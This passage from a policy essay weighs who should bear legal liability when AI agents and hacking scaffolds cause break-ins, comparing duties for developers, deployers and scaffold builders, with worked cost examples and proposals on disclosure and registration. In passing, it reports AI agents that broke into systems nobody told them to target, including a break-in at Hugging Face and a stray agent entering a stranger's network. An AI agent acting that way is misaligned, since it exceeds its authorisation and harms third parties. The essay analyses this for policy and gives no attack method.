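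Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, although society relies on them to do both. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to test its model in a better scaffold, and each later break-in will cost the victim $20 million. If the developer never runs the test, the chance that a court finds it negligent might be 20%. If the model scores 80% on the test and the developer releases it anyway, that chance might rise to 90%. The developer's expected payment for each break-in would then rise from $4 million to $18 million. The developer could use the result to add safeguards, but those cost money too.

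Strict liability may reduce a developer's incentive to avoid testing its model, as a reader argued in response to *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a proposal posted on an online forum after the Hugging Face break-in. If the developer must pay $20 million whether or not it ran the test, it gains nothing by staying ignorant, and the test might reveal a cheap safeguard. However, the developer might still avoid testing, because the victim would have to prove that the model caused the harm and the test records could help prove it.

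Ramakrishnan thinks changes to liability rules can't adequately solve the problem, and calls for regulation that gives government bodies or neutral experts the power to check that developers investigate and reduce risks. Courts could also help by treating a failure to run realistic tests as careless in itself. The developer in the example would then have less to gain from skipping the test.

Two of Ramakrishnan's proposed changes to negligence law would help the harmed company. The first would let victims claim for economic loss when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. The second would let a victim take its case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness when the behaviour closely resembles a crime. Both would probably apply to an agent that strays from its customer's test network and breaks into a stranger's. They may help less if a criminal ordered the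 attack, because the model would then have done what its user asked.

### The deployer

The case against the deployer starts from the choice to use the system:

1. A model and scaffold do little harm until someone runs them for a purpose.
2. The deployer chooses the purpose and the target, and can supervise the run.
3. The maker of a tool with lawful uses should not answer for its misuse unless the maker knew, or had reason to know, that the user would misuse it.
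4. The deployer should therefore answer for the harm.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, expressed this view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Asked about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website, he refused to treat AI agents as having wills of their own. According to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026), he said that "the man who wielded the hammer" should suffer the consequences. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarised his remarks as a warning to businesses that use agents.

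Ferguson also said that in many such cases, audit trails show that people had instructed the agents to do what they did. But OpenAI says nobody told its models to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI was also the developer, scaffold builder and deployer in that case, so holding it responsible doesn't settle who should answer when those are separate parties.

The FTC accused Rytr, which sells AI writing tools, of giving its users the means to deceive consumers, because a business could use one of the tools to write fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) that the same reasoning would make lawbreakers of people who sell pencils and printers. He argued that the supplier of a tool with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it unlawfully. This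 limit does not protect the supplier of a tool with no reasonable lawful use. With Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

The dissent concerned consumer deception, but its test can also be applied to hacking. The maker of a general coding scaffold would normally escape liability. ARTEX had a lawful use in authorised security testing, so liability would depend on what its programmer knew about the people who downloaded it. A programmer who lets anyone download the code knows very little about its users. The test therefore gives builders little reason to check their users, although "reason to know" might cover a builder who ignores obvious signs of crime.

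In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier also places responsibility on the deployer, but compares the deployer to an employer instead of a person holding a tool. He argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires people to write its summaries is liable for their errors, so it should also be liable for errors in summaries written by an AI. Otherwise, companies could escape liability by replacing their staff with AI.

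But the deployer may be unable to pay, or to judge the risk of a model it can't inspect. An individual could set up a limited company just to run the agent, as a reader of the forum proposal pointed out, leaving victims to sue a company with no assets. Hacking laws may not help either. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) reports testimony by law professor Paul Ohm that these laws extend poorly to agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, so a deployer who didn't intend the agent's access may not have broken it.

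Contracts could give deployers more protection. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, fears that broad tort liability would harm the AI industry as he thinks it has harmed other American industries. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he proposes that developers and their business customers divide the risk by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms. A developer might agree to cover large losses for a florist but much smaller ones for a hospital. In exchange, the developer would receive protection from tort claims.

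A reader of Ball's essay objected that the hard question is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. Ball's contracts could include compensation for strangers, but the strangers would have no say in the amount. A criminal, or someone who downloads open weights, might never sign such a contract. Ball doesn't expect the system to handle catastrophic harm alone, and suggests adding technical standards or collective insurance like that of the nuclear power industry.

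### Sharing the duty

The argument for dividing the duty starts from the different things each party can do:

1. Each party can take some precautions that the others can't.
2. Preventing harm costs society least when each precaution falls to the party that can take it most cheaply.
3. Which party that is depends on how the developer released the model, who wrote the scaffold and what the deployer wants to do.
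4. The law should therefore divide the duties, and let them shift as control shifts.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). That party may not be the most blameworthy. *Position*, a paper on AI agents by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), puts a similar question at the centre of liability law: "Who is best able to prevent harms?"

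Suppose 100 customers use the new scaffold to test their own networks, and each has a 1% chance of carelessly causing a $20 million loss to someone else. The total expected loss is $20 million. Suppose also that any one of the following precautions would prevent nearly all of it.

| Precaution | Who takes it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to a list of approved targets by default | Scaffold builder | $100,000 |
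| Run the agent in a sandbox, at $5,000 per customer | Deployers | $500,000 |
| Filter requests for cyberattacks, which also blocks some honest work | Developer | $3 million |

Each precaution is worth taking if nobody takes the others, but the scaffold builder can prevent these accidents with the least effort. The builder's precautions wouldn't stop a deliberate attack, because an attacker would delete the list of approved targets and wouldn't use the sandbox. If the model is hosted, only the developer's filter might still work. If the weights are open, the attacker can remove the filter too, which leaves the developer's decision before release and the potential victims' own security.

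Courts will seldom have the figures they need to tell which party could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Where that party is hard to identify, Calabresi suggested placing the cost of the harm on the party that can most easily pay others to take precautions. A developer that sells hosted access is often in that position, because it already has contracts with many scaffold firms and could offer better terms to those with safe default settings.

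Chen (2026), as summarised by Riegler and colleagues, would match each party's obligations to the control it has. The less control a downstream company has, the more the model's provider would have to disclose to it. For example, a customer who can use a model only over the internet would be entitled to more information from the provider than a firm that has the weights and can run its own tests.

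Joint liability, which already applies to some claims in California and the EU, protects the victim if the scaffold builder has no money. But a developer that might have to pay a small builder's share may refuse to deal with small builders.

Compulsory insurance would reduce that risk and could also reward precautions. If a $5,000 sandbox cut a customer's chance of causing a $20 million loss from 1% to 0.1%, the insurer's expected cost would fall from $200,000 to $20,000, so it could offer a discount that paid for the sandbox. However, insurers generally don't cover a policyholder's deliberate crimes, and they have little data on how much danger a new scaffold will add.

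Sharing the duty may also bring back the problem of many hands, because each party can assume that another will act. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* instead proposes placing full responsibility, regardless of fault, on the one party best able to prevent harm, so that companies invest in safety rather than in paperwork that makes them look blameless. It assigns this responsibility to whoever runs the model, which appears to mean the developer when it hosts the model itself, and the individual when someone runs open weights at home.

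This rule is easy to understand, and a company can't escape it by switching to an open model. But the proposal would also apply to criminal law, where courts would ask whether the AI had intent even if nobody at the company did. One reader compared this to treating a dog's owner as if the owner had bitten the victim. The proposal also gives the scaffold builder no duty, even when a list of approved targets would be the easiest precaution.

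When several parties share the duty, the law can avoid much of the confusion by assigning each task to a named party. For example, it could require sellers of hacking scaffolds to limit by default which systems the scaffolds can target. If the law only told everyone to take "appropriate" care, each party might wait for the others to act. Joint liability can then let victims collect compensation without first working out which party failed.

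### Disclosure, incident reports and registration

Each party needs information that the others have. Legislators could require developers to disclose their test conditions, require companies to warn one another of dangerous results, or require builders to register high-risk scaffolds.

| Proposal | Effect in the running example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of test conditions | Buyers learn that 35% came from a plain scaffold | Nobody has to act on it |
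| Reports between the parties | The developer learns of the 80% before the scaffold goes on sale | The developer can do little if the weights are open |
| Registration of high-risk scaffolds | Authorities know who sells the scaffold and how the firm tested it | Criminals and anonymous builders won't register |

Disclosure is the easiest duty to justify. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish each capability result as a lower bound, with the conditions under which they obtained it. This takes little extra work, since the testers already have the information. But disclosure could show attackers where a developer's tests were weak, so a developer might give some details only to auditors and established customers.

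Reports between the parties would do more to prevent harm. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw before they publish it, and a scaffold firm could likewise tell the model's developer about a dangerous test score before publishing it. With a few weeks' notice, a developer that hosts its model could repeat the test and add a filter. But the firm may avoid testing if victims can later use its report to prove that it knew of the danger. Legislators could bar victims from using the report as evidence of fault but let them prove the same facts in other ways.

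Registration would help victims and regulators find the responsible firm, but it requires defining a high-risk scaffold. A definition based on what a scaffold can do may include every good coding tool, while one limited to scaffolds sold for hacking would let builders avoid registration by calling the product something else. Registration could also burden defenders, since open scaffolds make it easier to test systems as well as to attack them. A rule limited to companies that sell attack scaffolds or run them as a service would avoid some of these problems, but it would not cover free code like ARTEX.

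Good records would support all three proposals. Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to push companies to keep tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what the agent was allowed to do and which limits applied. These logs would help most when a company is trying to show that it behaved well, and least when an attacker runs the whole system privately.

### Three cases

The positions give different results depending on how the developer released the model and what the scaffold is for. The last column covers both hosted and open models.

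| Who bears the duty | Hosted model, general scaffold | Open weights, general scaffold | Purpose-built attack scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold builder | Assesses the system; the developer keeps monitoring | Assesses the system; the developer tests before release | Can best foresee the danger, but may ignore the duty |
| Developer, under strict liability | Pays, but can filter use and raise prices | Pays with little income or control, so may stop publishing weights | Pays if its model caused the harm, and may seek a share from the builder |
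| Deployer | Pays, though it can't inspect the model | Pays, if the victim can find it | Pays; the builder also pays if it knew of the misuse |
| All three | Developer filters, builder sets safe defaults, deployer supervises | Developer decides before release; builder and deployer do the rest | Builder checks users; developer blocks them if it hosts the model |

The duty is easiest to share when the model is hosted, because each party can still do something useful after release. Strict liability also works fairly well for hosted models, since the developer can respond to the risk it is liable for.

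The duty is hardest to assign when a model's weights are open. Making the developer pay for all harm could end the publication of powerful models, which benefits people who study them or use them for defence, while making only the deployer liable may leave victims without compensation. Withholding one model's weights may also not achieve much for long if rivals release equally capable models. The UK AI Security Institute reported on 30 April 2026, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, that a second developer's model had matched it on expert cyber tasks, scoring 71.4% to Mythos's 68.6%. Riegler and colleagues conclude that restrictions still delay particular attacks, but do less to delay the general spread of hacking ability.

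The builder of a scaffold designed for attacks has the weakest excuse, because it chose to make attacks easier, knows what its tools do and can often check its users before supplying them. A builder that sells to security firms under contract can meet these duties at reasonable cost. A builder that works for criminals won't meet them, so authorities would have to rely on criminal law, model developers' controls over hosted models, and the targets' own security.

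### Where the positions agree

A deployer who deliberately attacks someone is responsible for the attack under every position. A company could not escape responsibility by blaming the AI under any of them, although people disagree about whether it should also pay when it took reasonable care. Even if the arguments for placing the duty on other parties are right, the developer still has good reason to test a model before publishing its weights.

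They also mostly agree that knowledge adds to responsibility. A scaffold firm that measured 80% and hid the result would have a poor defence under negligence and under the duty that Riegler and colleagues propose. It would also have a poor defence under Ferguson's test for suppliers if it also had reason to suspect its customer. A developer that learned of the 80% and kept advertising the model as safe would have a similarly poor defence. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, Ferguson wants the FTC to use its power over deception against AI providers that misrepresent what their products can do.

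The sharpest disagreement is over accidents in which nobody who could pay was careless. Suppose a volunteer wrote the scaffold, a customer with no money or insurance misused it by mistake, and the developer had tested its model thoroughly. Under strict liability, the developer pays the $20 million. Under negligence, or a rule that only the deployer pays, the harmed company bears the loss. Joint liability doesn't help, because it lets the victim collect only from parties that are already liable. A compensation fund paid for by developers and scaffold firms could cover such losses, but legislators would have to decide how much each contributes, which would revive the same arguments about control, profit and foresight.
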